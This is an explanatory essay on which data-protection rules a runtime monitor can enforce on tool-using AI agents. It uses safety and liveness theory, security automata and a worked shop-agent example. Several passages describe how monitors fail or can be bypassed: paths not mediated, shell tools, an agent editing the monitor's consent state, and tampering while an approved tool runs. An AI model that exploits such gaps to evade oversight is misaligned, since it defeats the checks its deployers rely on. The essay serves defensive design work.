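# Which data-handling requirements a runtime monitor can enforce on AI agents

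## Agents, tool calls and monitors

A runtime monitor is a program that watches another program while it runs and can step in before that program breaks a rule. Developers increasingly put monitors around AI agents, which are systems in which a language model takes actions, such as reading a customer's file, sending an email or making a payment, as well as producing text. Many of the rules that matter for agents concern personal data. These rules may forbid a step, such as emailing a customer's home address to a stranger, or require one, such as deleting a file when the customer asks. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) identified which security rules a mechanism can enforce by monitoring a program's execution. The answer depends on whether a rule requires that nothing bad happens (safety) or that something good eventually happens (liveness), and privacy rules include both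 kinds.

### From proposal to effect

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), defines an AI agent as an AI system that uses language models to meet a goal. The agent breaks a task into subtasks and carries them out with tools, which may be databases, web services or programs on the user's machine.

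The language model cannot open a database by itself. It can only produce text, and a tool call is text in a fixed format: the name of a tool and the arguments for it, for example

```
{"name": "share_with_vendor",
 "arguments": {"vendor": "courier", "customer": "Alice"}}
```

The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of an industry standard for connecting models to tools, describes the usual order of steps. A server publishes a list of its tools, and the model selects one. The client, which is the software around the model, sends the call to the server. The server executes the call and returns a result, which the client passes to the model. The model then selects the next step. The AEPD points out that calls to outside services are in effect outputs of the system, although they are not the end result and do not go to the user. These calls can carry personal data even though the user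 may never see them.

The monitor acts after the model has chosen a tool call and before the server executes it. *ActGov* (2026) describes a monitor that intercepts each proposed call and lets it run only if the task's permissions cover it and no security rule forbids it. Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026), in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, built an interceptor that forwards the call, blocks it, or redacts it by removing a field the task does not need and then checking again. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, uses the term *gate* for a monitor that allows, blocks or replaces each proposed call before it runs. The gate has to act before the call runs because many effects, such as a sent email, are irreversible. A person can also do this job, and the Model Context Protocol recommends that a human always be able to deny a call.

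What a monitor can observe depends on where it sits. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, compare monitors that check tool calls and their arguments with monitors that work at a lower level, on the browser's web requests or the processes in which tools run. The lower-level monitors catch traffic that never appears as a tool call, but someone has to match web requests to rules. The slides *Science of Security Historical Perspective* summarise the classical ideal, the reference monitor of 1972, which intercepts every relevant event, blocks those that would violate the policy, and is safe from tampering. Intercepting every relevant event is hard with agents because, as Zhou and Zhang note, a single action may set off effects in other tools, in outside services and in further agents to which the first has delegated work.

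### A support agent and seven requirements

Take an online shop with a customer-support agent. The agent has five tools:

- `read_record` fetches a customer's record from the shop's database.
- `send_email` sends a text to any address.
- `share_with_vendor` passes data from a record to another company, such as a courier.
- `delete_record` erases a record.
- `notify_user` puts a notice in the customer's account.

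Researchers test agents in similar set-ups. For instance, *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree (2026)* uses the airline and retail parts of tau2-bench, a public benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated customer, reads and writes a database, and has a written policy on which changes it may make.

The shop wants its agent to meet seven requirements:

- **(A)** Never email personal data to an unapproved address.
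- **(B)** Use a customer's data only after the customer has consented.
- **(C)** Stop using the data once the customer revokes consent.
- **(D)** Delete a record within 30 days of a request.
- **(E)** Eventually delete every record collected.
- **(F)** Notify the user when the agent shares their data.
- **(G)** Let disclosures depend only on what the stated purpose authorises.

"Use" covers reading a record, emailing its contents and sharing them. It does not cover deleting the record or sending a notice, because otherwise C would forbid a step that D requires. F does not specify whether the notice must come before, with or after the sharing, and a real rule would have to specify this. Unlike E, D has a deadline.

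G differs from the other requirements. Suppose the stated purpose is delivery, and the agent marks a parcel "urgent" only when the customer's record mentions an illness. The courier receives an address and the word "urgent", which both look harmless, and no medical data leaves the shop. But the agent has still broken G, because it used medical data to decide what to disclose, and the purpose of delivery did not authorise that use.

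The requirements also differ in how much history a monitor must store. A monitor can check A using the proposed email, the list of approved addresses and some way of recognising personal data. B and C depend on what the customer did earlier, perhaps weeks before, so a monitor that evaluates each call in isolation cannot check them.

### Events, traces and policies

An *event* is one recorded step, such as a tool call, a user's request or a tick of the clock. Formally, it is a name with arguments, such as `share_with_vendor(courier, Alice)`. Many events are not actions by the agent, such as Alice giving or revoking consent. In the system of Kahani and colleagues, which checks agents against parts of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a consent event comes only from the application's own consent mechanism, such as an explicit opt-in. A user's message saying "I already agreed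 yesterday" does not create a consent event.

A *trace* is the sequence of events in one run, with their times. A short example is `consent(Alice)` followed by `read_record(Alice)`. A trace may be finite, or infinite if the agent runs with no planned end, but at any moment a monitor has observed only a finite part of it.

A *policy* separates acceptable behaviour from unacceptable behaviour. Usually one can treat it as a set of traces, namely those that comply. Requirement A is then the set of all traces in which no `send_email` event carries personal data to an address off the approved list. For B, Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić, in *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification*, give a formula in metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL), a language for rules about events, their data and their timing. Slightly simplified, it is

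```
ALWAYS (FORALL data, user, purpose.
   uses(data, user, purpose) IMPLIES ONCE consent(user, purpose))
```

At every point in the trace where the agent uses a user's data for some purpose, the user has consented to that purpose at or before that point.

Here is a run of the support agent up to day 6. Alice's own address is on the approved list.

| No. | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | `consent(Alice)` |
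| 2 | 0 | `read_record(Alice)` |
| 3 | 0 | `send_email(Alice's address, order details)` |
| 4 | 1 | `share_with_vendor(courier, Alice's street address)` |
| 5 | 1 | `notify_user(Alice, "We gave your address to the courier")` |
| 6 | 4 | `revoke_consent(Alice)` |
| 7 | 4 | `request_deletion(Alice)` |
| 8 | 6 | `read_record(Alice)` |

A holds so far, because the only email went to an approved address. F also holds if a notice just after the sharing is good enough. C is broken because event 8 uses Alice's data two days after she revoked consent, and nothing the agent does later can undo that.

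B still holds, because the formula requires only that Alice consented at some point before each use, and she did so in event 1. C therefore has to be a separate requirement.

D is undecided. Alice asked for deletion on day 4, so the agent has until day 34 to delete her record. Deleting it on day 20, for example, would satisfy D, while keeping it past day 34 would violate D. E depends on the same deletion, but an observer could never declare E violated, because the deletion could still happen later. These eight events cannot settle G, because that would require knowing what the agent would have sent the courier if Alice's record had contained something else.

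### Sound and transparent monitors

From here on, a *monitor* is something that watches the agent's events and can intervene in them, such as a gate that blocks event 8. Once a monitor intervenes, the trace the agent proposed differs from the trace that took effect. Kahani and colleagues store both, as an accepted trace without the blocked events and an audit trace for compliance reviewers that also includes every blocked or redacted event.

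When the agent proposes a trace *s*, the trace that takes effect under monitor *m* is *m*(*s*). The monitor is *sound* for a policy *P* if *m*(*s*) is in *P* for every *s*, so the result complies whatever the agent tries. A gate that blocks all email is sound for A. The monitor is *transparent* for *P* if *m*(*s*) = *s* whenever *s* is in *P*, so it does not change compliant traces. A gate that never blocks anything is transparent for A.

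Neither of those gates is useful. It is hard to have both properties at once, which for A means blocking an email exactly when it would carry personal data to an unapproved address. Hublet, Basin and Krstić, in *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, say "correct" where others say "sound". The definitions also vary slightly. Ray requires a transparent gate to match a compliant agent's proposals at every step, so the gate may not even delay a harmless call.

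A monitor can block legitimate actions and still miss violations. One baseline that Kahani and colleagues tested was a keyword filter that blocks any tool call containing fields such as a date of birth or a government ID number. They applied it to a bank-onboarding agent, which needs those fields to do its job. The filter wrongly interfered with 98% of ordinary, compliant dialogues. It also let through every attack designed to make the agent use data without consent, because it kept no record of who had consented to what.

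### Preventing, reporting and fining

In computer science, enforcing a requirement means preventing violations of it, whereas a *passive monitor* only detects and reports them. In the trace above, a passive monitor would log event 8 and perhaps alert someone, but the agent would already have read the record.

*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 120 customer-service tasks in regulated fields such as banking and insurance. Its software enforces one rule during the run by submitting a form only after the customer has confirmed the draft. It grades other duties, such as telling a bank customer that a dispute needs written confirmation, after the run. Of 840 runs, 55.5% reached the right outcome but failed the check on how the agent got there. The exact figure is uncertain because most of those failures rest only on the verdict of an AI judge, which agreed with a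 human expert on 88% of the traces used to develop it. A bank can learn from this grading that a customer missed a notice, but the grading comes too late to ensure that the customer receives it during the run.

In another test, one model, gpt-5.4, could submit forms directly instead of going through the gate. The share of its runs that passed on both outcome and process fell from 20.8% to 0.8%, but nearly all of the drop came from checks on the submission step itself. Excluding those checks, the share was 18.3%, too close to 20.8% to tell apart. The gate enforced the one ordering its designers had built into it but made little difference to compliance with the other duties.

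In their paper on the GDPR, Hublet and colleagues explain that enforcement in law typically refers to what officials do to end or penalise a violation, such as imposing a fine, whereas runtime enforcement aims to prevent the violation. They doubt that fines alone will achieve widespread compliance, given how poorly most organisations implement the present rules. Still, a monitor does not replace the law or shift liability. In its *Tech futures* report on agentic AI, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, holds organisations responsible for the compliance of the agents they deploy. It considers having no means to monitor or stop an agent's activity a sign of poor implementation.

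### The question

A monitor's powers are defined by which events it sees, which it can prevent, change or bring about itself, and whether it has a clock. Given a policy and a set of powers, is there a monitor with those powers that is both sound and transparent for the policy, whatever agent it is put around?

The condition "whatever agent" is deliberately strong, because a guarantee that holds only for well-behaved agents would be of little use to the shop. Kahani and colleagues ran their tests with an agent that never refuses a request, arguing that a model's own restraint varies between versions and that attackers can persuade the model to abandon it. The support agent presents seven cases to settle, A to G, and the answer to each may change when the monitor gains or loses a power.

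## Safety and liveness properties

A monitor can prevent a violation only if the agent commits it at a particular moment. In Alice's run, the agent violates requirement C at event 8. If the shop keeps her record forever, it fails to do what requirement E requires, but there is no particular moment at which it commits the violation.

Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, introduced the distinction between safety and liveness properties for programs in which several processes run at once. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. One of Lamport's examples of safety is that a program given correct input never stops with incorrect output, and the matching liveness property is that the program stops. A program that loops forever never gives a wrong answer, so it has the safety property but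 lacks the liveness property.

Safety and liveness need different proofs. To prove safety, one shows that a condition holds at the start and that every step preserves it. This method does not work for liveness. In Lamport's main example, one process puts messages into a buffer and another takes them out. Runs in which only one process ever gets a turn do not affect the safety proof, but a liveness proof has to exclude them by assumption. The shop cannot make a similar assumption about its agent, because the monitor has to work with any agent, including one that never deletes anything.

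A safety property in this sense forbids an event, whether or not that protects anyone from harm. "Never tell customers about a data breach" is a safety property, while "eventually tell every customer about the breach" is a liveness property. People who work on AI safety may want properties of both kinds. The two senses of "safety" overlap, since Schneider observes that safety-critical systems mostly need safety properties in the technical sense. But an agent that does nothing satisfies A, B and C, and it would not be a good support agent. In a later note on *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport explains that the terms came from Petri nets, a formal model of concurrent systems, where their exact meanings are so different that the liveness of a Petri net is not a liveness property in the sense used here.

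### The formal definitions

Alpern and Schneider (1985) made the distinction precise in *Defining Liveness*. They treat traces as infinite sequences of events. Let *P* be a trace property, *s* and *t* traces, and *u* a finite sequence of events. The notation *s*[*i*] means the first *i* events of *s*, and *u*·*t* means *u* followed by *t*.

```
Safety:     ∀s ( s ∉ P  ⇒  ∃i ∀t  s[i]·t ∉ P )
Liveness:   ∀u ∃t  u·t ∈ P
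```

In words, *P* is a safety property if every trace that violates it has a finite beginning after which every continuation violates it too. That beginning is a *bad prefix*. *P* is a liveness property if every finite trace has at least one continuation that satisfies *P*, so that there are no bad prefixes at all. (A footnote in the paper quotes Cicero: "While there's life there's hope.")

The definitions put few limits on what the bad or good thing may be. The bad thing must happen at an identifiable point, but the good thing may be something no single event completes, such as a process making progress infinitely often. Alpern and Schneider doubt that anyone could prove such definitions correct, because "good thing" and "bad thing" are not well-defined, but they argue that liveness could not be any broader. If some finite trace had no compliant continuation, that trace would itself be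 a bad thing, and the property would be partly a prohibition.

### The bad-prefix test

A requirement is a safety property if every trace that violates it reaches a point after which no continuation could satisfy the requirement. It is a liveness property if no finite trace reaches such a point. Some requirements are neither, because some of their violating traces reach such a point and others do not.

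*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026), which presents a language for rules about tool calls, counts a rule as enforceable during a run if at least one bad prefix exists. This test is too loose, because a rule can pass it without being a safety property. "Use only after consent, and eventually delete" passes because it has bad prefixes, such as a read without consent. But an agent can also violate the rule by obtaining consent and then keeping the record forever, and a monitor that looks for bad prefixes would never detect that violation.

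For the shop's requirements the test gives these results. It does not apply to G, which is not a trace property.

| Requirement | What completes a bad prefix | Class |
|---|---|---|
| A: no personal data to unapproved addresses | The offending email | Safety |
| B: use only after consent | A use with no earlier consent | Safety |
| C: no use after revocation | A use after revocation, without new consent | Safety |
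| D: delete within 30 days of a request | The clock passing the deadline | Safety, if time keeps advancing |
| E: eventually delete every record | Nothing | Liveness |
| F: notify when sharing | Depends on when the notice is due | Safety or liveness |

For A, B and C, the bad prefix ends with an action by the agent, which may look harmless by itself. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a monitor for agents, describes a run in which an agent processes dashcam video for a self-driving car. One tool estimates the camera's motion, and another uses the estimate to find moving objects. The rules require a validation step in between, but the agent skipped it. Each call was well-formed and the final output passed its format check, so the violation was visible only in the whole sequence.

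New consent does not repair an old violation of C. *Monitoring the GDPR*, by Arfelt, Basin and Debois, states the rule so that each use needs either a consent that the person has not since revoked or another legal ground. If Alice consents again on day 10, the agent may read her record from then on, but the read on day 6 still violates C.

### Why D has a bad prefix and E has none

Any finite run of the support agent, however badly it has behaved, can be extended to a trace that satisfies E. The agent has collected only finitely many records, so the extension can consist of a `delete_record` event for each one still in the database, with nothing collected afterwards. E therefore has no bad prefix.

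The same trick fails for D. Once day 34 has passed with Alice's record still in the database, every continuation violates D, even one that begins with a deletion. In *On Obligations*, Hilty, Basin and Pretschner likewise define a duty as violated once no possible future would fulfil it. In their example, a person must send a message within three time steps of gaining access to some data. Sending nothing at steps 0 to 3 does not yet violate the duty, but still having sent nothing at step 4 does.

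This result for D depends on the assumption, made by Arfelt and colleagues, that time always eventually advances. Without it, an infinite trace could contain no deletion and have every event after some point dated day 20. Such a trace violates D but has no bad prefix, because a deletion on day 20 could still follow at every point. *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (Henzinger, 1992) treats the general case by defining safety and liveness relative to a condition such as the progress of time. Under these definitions, "eventually" is still liveness, while "within a certain time" behaves much like safety.

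The trace also has to record the passage of time. If it contains only tool calls and the agent makes none after day 20, no event marks the end of day 34. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues) therefore includes clock ticks among the events. In its example, a delivery must follow each request within three time units, and a tick completes the violation if no delivery has occurred. A monitor cannot prevent a tick, so D being a safety property does not guarantee that a monitor can enforce it.

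Requirements without deadlines may be rare in practice. Hilty and colleagues left liveness out of their language for data protection rules because, they argue, people generally set a time limit for an action. This seems reasonable for an organization that writes its own rules. A deletion in a hundred years would satisfy E, but a customer would expect it much sooner. Adding a deadline also lets an auditor check whether the requirement was met. But someone has to choose the number of days, and that choice changes the requirement.

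### Permission to act and a promise to act

Schneider's example from online commerce shows that a safety property can come close to guaranteeing an outcome without doing so. In the example, once a customer has paid, the seller may do nothing except provide the service. This is a safety property, because any other action after payment completes a bad prefix. A seller can still take the money and stop operating altogether without violating it. "Payment guarantees service" would rule that out, but it is not a safety property, because after any finite wait the service could still arrive.

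The shop could write a similar rule for deletion: after a deletion request, the agent does nothing else until it has deleted the record. A gate can check this rule at every call, but the rule doesn't guarantee deletion, because an agent that stops acting when it receives the request complies even though Alice's record stays in the database.

### Three meanings of "notify the user"

The class of F depends on the timing that its wording leaves open. The notice might have to come before the sharing, within some period after it, or at any time after it. In the notation of MFOTL, with three days as the period and the details of each event left out:

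```
F-before:      ALWAYS (shares IMPLIES ONCE notifies)
F-deadline:    ALWAYS (shares IMPLIES EVENTUALLY[0,3 days] notifies)
F-eventually:  ALWAYS (shares IMPLIES EVENTUALLY notifies)
```

`ONCE` means now or earlier, and `EVENTUALLY` means now or later. F-before is a safety property, and the sharing itself completes the bad prefix. F-deadline is also a safety property if time keeps advancing, but its bad prefix is complete only when three days have passed without a notice. F-eventually is a liveness property, because a notice can always come later.

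In Alice's run the notice came just after the sharing, which satisfies F-deadline and F-eventually but violates F-before.

F-before as written is also too permissive, since one notice to Alice in January would cover every later sharing of her data with any company. The same problem arises with approvals in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026). Its five general rules for agents require that destructive actions, switching off protections, payments, sending data out and changing device settings each be preceded in the trace by an approval or confirmation. Such a rule is precise only if it ties the approval to the particular object and to a time window. The shop could likewise require a notice that names the courier and is at most a day old. The requirement would still be a safety property, since a sharing without a matching notice would complete a bad prefix.

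### Every requirement splits in two

"Use only after consent, and eventually delete" combines a safety property, B, with a liveness property, E, but is itself neither. Alpern and Schneider proved that every trace property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof uses a topology in which safety properties are the closed sets and liveness properties are the dense sets.

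For any trace property *P*, let *S* be the set of all traces that contain no bad prefix for *P*. *S* is a safety property that includes every trace in *P*. It may also include traces that violate *P* without containing a bad prefix. Let *L* be the set of all traces except those in *S* that violate *P*. Then *P* is exactly the set of traces that are in both *S* and *L*.

The last step is to check that *L* is a liveness property, meaning that every finite trace *u* has a continuation in *L*. If some continuation of *u* satisfies *P*, that continuation is in *L*. If no continuation satisfies *P*, *u* is a bad prefix, so none of its continuations are in *S*. None of them are leftovers, then, and all of them are in *L*.

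In the example, any finite trace in which the agent never uses data without consent can still be extended to meet the requirement, because the agent can delete all the customer's records in the next few steps. So *S* is B. The traces that satisfy B but violate the full requirement are those in which the agent always had consent but kept some record forever. *L* excludes only these traces, so it contains every trace in which the agent either deletes every record or at some point uses data without consent. *L* is slightly weaker than E, but B and *L* together are equivalent to B and E together. The shop can have a gate check B and look for some other way to secure E.

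Combining requirements is less predictable than splitting them. The intersection of safety properties is always a safety property, so a monitor can treat A, B and C as one policy. But the intersection of liveness properties may not be a liveness property. For example, "eventually stop contacting Alice for good" and "keep sending Alice reminders of her rights forever" are both liveness properties, but no trace satisfies both, so even the empty trace is a bad prefix for the pair. Testing each requirement only on its own would miss this conflict.

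### When the agent stops

Alpern and Schneider's traces are infinite, but a support agent may shut down with a deletion still pending. Whether this violates E depends on how the policy treats finite traces.

Alpern and Schneider turn a finished run into an infinite one by repeating its final state forever. The agent has therefore violated E under their approach, because the record is still there in every repetition. However, the events up to the shutdown are not a bad prefix, because another run could begin with the same events and then delete the record.

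Schneider's later definition of safety covers finite traces directly, as do the definitions of safety and liveness in Khoury and Hallé's *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2018). The policy's author then has to decide whether each finite trace complies. Including finite traces can change a requirement's class. Basin and colleagues give an abstract example that one can translate as "every run begins with an identity check". Suppose the policy contains only infinite traces. Judged among infinite traces, it is a safety property, because no later event can repair a wrong first event. Once finite traces count too, the policy is no longer a safety property, because the empty trace violates it but can still be repaired by an identity check.

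The author may also excuse an agent that stops. The delivery rule of Basin and colleagues applies only if the system keeps running in the meantime. With a similar clause in E, the agent could comply by shutting down, which would be better for the shop than for Alice.

Monitors for AI agents usually work only with finite traces. In AgentLTL, "eventually delete" holds if a deletion occurs anywhere in the recorded run, so Elkoussy and Perez check such rules only after the run. Li and colleagues describe all of VIGIL's policies as finite-trace safety properties, including rules of the form "every X must lead to a later Y", which are liveness properties on infinite traces. This classification makes little difference to what the monitor can enforce. VIGIL blocks calls that break a prohibition or lack a precondition, but it checks for required later steps only when the run ends.

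The shop's definition of one run therefore matters. If a trace covers a single chat, it may end after ten minutes, with almost all of D's 30-day period remaining. A checker that counts every outstanding duty as a failure would then report a violation that has not happened, while one that excuses outstanding duties would never report any. For D, the trace has to follow the customer's record across chats for as long as the shop holds it.

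The shop could also log the end of each chat as an event and forbid the agent from ending a chat while a deletion is outstanding. This is a safety property, and the end of the chat is the last event in the bad prefix. An agent could still comply by never ending the chat.

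## Why a monitor that can only halt enforces only safety properties

The simplest monitor that can intervene is a *halting monitor*. Before each step, it compares the run so far with the policy and either allows the step or shuts the agent down permanently. Firewalls and the access checks in operating systems are examples. Schneider proved that a halting monitor can enforce only safety properties, using three premises about what information it has and when it can act.

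### The three premises

Suppose the monitor either accepts or rejects each trace, finite or infinite. As before, *s*[*i*] is the first *i* events of *s*, and *u*·*t* is the finite trace *u* followed by *t*.

```
Single runs:       an agent complies  ⇔  accept(s) for every trace s it can produce
No repair:         reject(u)  ⇒  reject(u·t) for every t
Finite rejection:  reject(s)  ⇒  reject(s[i]) for some i
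```

"Single runs" holds because the monitor observes one run and has no information about what the agent would have done in another. "No repair" holds because the monitor cannot predict what the agent will do next. Suppose *u* violates the policy, but some continuation of *u* would comply. The monitor cannot allow *u*, because the agent might stop there. It therefore has to reject *u*, which prevents any continuation. "Finite rejection" holds because the monitor has to halt the agent at a particular moment, when only finitely many events have happened.

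If a trace *s* violates the policy, then by "finite rejection" the monitor rejects some finite beginning *s*[*i*], and by "no repair" it rejects every continuation of *s*[*i*]. So *s*[*i*] is a bad prefix. Since every violating trace has a bad prefix, the policy is by definition a safety property.

Soundness and transparency give another argument. A sound monitor has to halt every violating trace before some event. It has the same information about any other trace that begins with the same events, so it would halt that trace at the same point. If the monitor is also transparent, none of these traces can comply. Ray uses much the same argument for gates around tool-using agents.

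Without the restriction to "single runs", a policy could compare runs, as G does, and watching one run would not be enough to enforce it. A mechanism that changes the program can sometimes enforce more. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), give the example of a file whose existence must stay secret. Rewriting the program to omit the file from its directory listings keeps its existence secret, without anyone having to determine whether the original program would have reacted to the file.

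E conflicts with one of the other two premises, and which one depends on how the shop judges finite traces. Suppose a run that ends with Alice's record still in the database counts as a violation. The monitor then has to reject the trace as soon as the agent collects the record, although a later deletion would repair it, so "no repair" fails. Halting at that point would stop agents that were going to delete the record, and waiting would not protect against an agent that stops before deleting it. If the shop instead excuses unfinished runs, every finite trace complies and "finite rejection" fails. Keeping the record forever is still a violation, but the monitor never has grounds to halt the agent.

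### A security automaton for requirement C

Schneider also described how to build the monitor from a *security automaton*, which has a set of states, one or more starting states, and a transition function that gives the possible next states for each state and event. The monitor runs the automaton alongside the agent. It allows the agent's next step if the automaton has a transition for it, and otherwise halts the agent.

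Schneider's first example forbids sending any message after reading a file:

| State | `FileRead` | `Send` | Any other step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No file read | Go to "file read" | Stay | Stay |
| File read | Stay | No transition: halt | Stay |

This rule prevents leaks by forbidding a much broader set of actions, including some that leak nothing. If reading a customer's record counted as a file read, Alice's run would have ended at event 3, when the agent emailed Alice her own order details.

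Requirement C needs an automaton of the same shape, but with a way back, because Alice may consent again:

| State | `revoke_consent` | `consent` | Use of Alice's data | Any other step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not revoked | Go to "revoked" | Stay | Stay | Stay |
| Revoked | Stay | Go to "not revoked" | No transition: halt | Stay |

In Alice's run, the automaton stays in "not revoked" for events 1 to 5 and moves to "revoked" at event 6. Event 7, the deletion request, is not a use, so the automaton stays in "revoked". That state has no transition for event 8, `read_record(Alice)`, so the monitor halts the agent before it reads the record.

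A table with a state for every combination of customers would be enormous. Schneider's remedy is to store the state in variables and write each transition as a condition with an update:

```
state:  revoked = {}      (a set of customers)

revoke_consent(c)                         →  add c to revoked
consent(c)                                →  remove c from revoked
use of c's data, if c is not in revoked   →  no change
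any other event that is not a use         →  no change
```

If the agent tries to use the data of someone in `revoked`, no line applies and the monitor halts it. The shop can run automata for A, B and C side by side and halt the agent as soon as one of them has no transition.

In principle, a security automaton may need unlimited memory, for example to enforce a rule that some variable must always equal the sum of all its earlier values. Schneider expected practical policies to need little storage, and C fits that expectation because it needs one entry for each customer who has revoked consent.

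### Refusing a call instead of halting the agent

Halting the agent at event 8 keeps it from reading Alice's record, but it also keeps the agent from carrying out her deletion request. Monitors for AI agents therefore tend to refuse only the offending call and let the agent continue. The monitor in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) also returns feedback on each refusal so that the agent can try something else. Such a monitor could block the support agent from reading the record on day 6 and still let it delete the record on day 20.

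Refusing calls is better for the shop, but it does not make liveness properties enforceable. According to Schneider, a monitor that can refuse a step or halt the agent enforces the same class of policies as one that can only halt. A monitor that could refuse steps but never halt the agent would enforce a smaller class. For example, a rule might limit how many steps a user can wait for a resource. Halting the agent stops the count, but an agent that continues after each refusal may use up the limit. Ray found that letting a gate replace one call with another does not enlarge the class either.

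The choice does matter when a policy restricts when the program may stop. Hamlen and colleagues consider the rule that a program must perform a certain action before it terminates. A monitor that can only terminate the program cannot enforce this rule, because terminating the program before it performs the action would break the rule. The same is true of the shop's rule against ending a chat while a deletion is outstanding. A gate can refuse the call that ends the chat, but a monitor that shuts the agent down would end the chat too.

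### Policies that a monitor cannot decide

Schneider's theorem states that every policy a halting monitor can enforce is a safety property. The converse is false, because a halting monitor cannot enforce some safety properties, such as D with its deadline.

Basin and colleagues show that a monitor able to prevent every kind of event can enforce a policy if and only if the policy is a safety property, the empty trace complies, and an algorithm can decide whether any given finite trace is the beginning of a compliant one. The empty trace has to comply because the monitor cannot correct anything before the agent has started.

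In *Foundations for the run-time analysis of software systems* (2000), Viswanathan made explicit that a monitor needs an algorithm to detect violations. Without this condition, requirements about the future could count as safety properties. In the model of Hamlen and colleagues, the monitor may read the code of the program it watches. "This program will eventually halt" is then true or false from the first event onwards, so it meets all three of Schneider's premises. But no algorithm can decide it for every program, and no monitor can enforce it.

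Viswanathan showed that the premises, together with decidability, describe the *co-recursively enumerable* policies. For these, a program that searches through an agent's possible runs will eventually find a violation if one exists, but may search forever if there is none. Hamlen and colleagues found that even this class includes policies the monitor can't enforce. In one of their examples, a program borrows a resource and later declares that it has finished with it. The monitor can block the declaration but not any later use, so it would have to know at the time of the declaration whether the program might use the resource again. This is as hard as knowing whether a program will halt.

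B and C avoid this difficulty because the monitor only has to look up a customer's consent. To enforce A, the monitor must decide whether an email contains personal data, and Ray points out that only a fallible judge can do this. The judge is often another language model. Ray tested such judges on the related task of stopping agents that had received malicious instructions. Over 949 runs, a gate with a small model as its judge cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it also blocked 78% of all calls, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A gate for A is sound only if its judge misses no personal data, and a judge that strict may block most of the agent's legitimate email.

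Checking a set of rules in advance can be harder than enforcing it. Ray proved that if rules may use two counters that go up and down and can be tested for zero, no algorithm can always tell whether a rule could ever block anything. Such an algorithm exists for a more limited language, in which counters only go up and cannot be compared with each other. That language can still express spending caps and "send nothing after access is revoked".

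### Complete mediation and isolation

The automaton for C can stop a use of data only if that use reaches it as an event. Schneider makes the same point about "no send after file read", warning that there may be many ways to send a message, some of them deep inside the system, and that the definition of `Send` has to include them all. The requirement that every relevant action pass through the monitor is called *complete mediation*.

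The shop can meet it fairly easily while its agent has five narrow tools. Adding a shell, a tool that runs any command, would make it much harder, because the agent could copy the customer database without producing a `read_record` event. *Tether* (2026) gives the example of a rule that forbids uploading a file if the agent copied it from a particular data file and has not rewritten it since. The rule can refer to writing and copying directly if they are separate tools, but with a shell each event is just a string of command text, so the rule becomes an approximation.

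Designers disagree about whether to monitor tool calls or lower-level activity. The system in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) checks tool calls, and its rules can also refer to messages between agents. *Kairos* (2026) instead monitors all input and output of the agent's environment and closes every other channel. *AgentBouncer* (2026) intercepts system calls, the requests that programs make to the core of the operating system, so it can block one harmful operation inside a tool call and let the rest proceed.

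Complete mediation is easy to overestimate. *Governed MCP* (2026), which builds a monitor into an operating system, originally claimed that all 123 paths from agent to system went through the monitor. It withdrew the claim after a new count found 59 paths, 43 of which went through the monitor.

The monitor also has to be *isolated*, so that the agent cannot tamper with it. If the support agent could write to the set `revoked`, it could remove Alice's name and then read her record. The agent also must not be able to bypass the gate while an approved tool is running. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes or sends messages in a mailbox while a tool is reading it. The mailbox has then changed since the gate approved the tool.

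### Turning a duty into a precondition

Given these conditions, a gate can enforce B and C, and it can enforce A to the extent that its judge is reliable. D, E and the later-notice versions of F constrain what happens in the future. Hilty and colleagues call such a requirement an *obligation*, and a requirement on the past and present a *provision*. A monitor that can only block cannot enforce "eventually delete", but the shop can give it a different rule that serves a similar purpose.

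*Obligations and Their Interaction with Programs* (Dougherty, Fisler and Krishnamurthi, 2007) proposes approximating obligations that have no definite point of violation. To be useful, a safety property that replaces E must forbid some traces that E allows. E has no bad prefix, so the tightest safety property that includes every trace satisfying E is the set of all traces, and a monitor for that property would never block anything.

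One option is to enforce a stricter policy. If every trace that satisfies the new policy also satisfies the old one, enforcing the new one enforces both. Schneider warns that a stricter policy may forbid harmless runs and, at the extreme, all runs. For example, "Never collect any record" is a safety property and implies E, but the shop could not operate under it.

An easier solution for F is to enforce F-before, the safety property that requires the notice first. The gate blocks `share_with_vendor(courier, Alice)` until the agent has sent Alice a notice that names the courier. Li and colleagues similarly require an agent to fulfil its duties in a workflow before it releases its output.

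The precondition ensures that a notice is sent before any data is shared, whatever the agent does. But if the notification service fails, no parcels go out, and if the sharing fails after the notice, Alice has received a false message. The precondition also changes the duty, because a notice sent beforehand does not satisfy a requirement to report afterwards what the agent actually shared.

The method works for F because the agent's own action triggers the duty, and the gate can hold that action back until the agent has fulfilled the duty. In D, the trigger is Alice's request, which the shop should not block. In E, the trigger is the collection of a record, which the gate could block, but the agent cannot delete a record before collecting it. The shop could at most require a preparatory step, such as setting an automatic expiry date in the database before the agent stores anything. The gate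 would then guarantee that the date is set, but the deletion would depend on the database.

### Withholding further work

A monitor can also encourage deletion by blocking another action until the deletion happens. Suppose the shop adds a tool, `create_record`, that stores a new customer's details, and a rule that the agent may not create new records while any deletion request more than 20 days old is outstanding. This is a milder version of the rule that the agent do nothing else until it has deleted the record.

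This is a safety property too. The bad prefix ends with a `create_record` call made while an overdue request is open, and no later deletion undoes that violation. A gate with a clock can enforce the rule, even though it cannot stop time from passing. Basin and colleagues give the similar example of a rule that nobody may log in for three time units after a failed attempt. The monitor cannot control the failure or the passing of time, but it can refuse the login.

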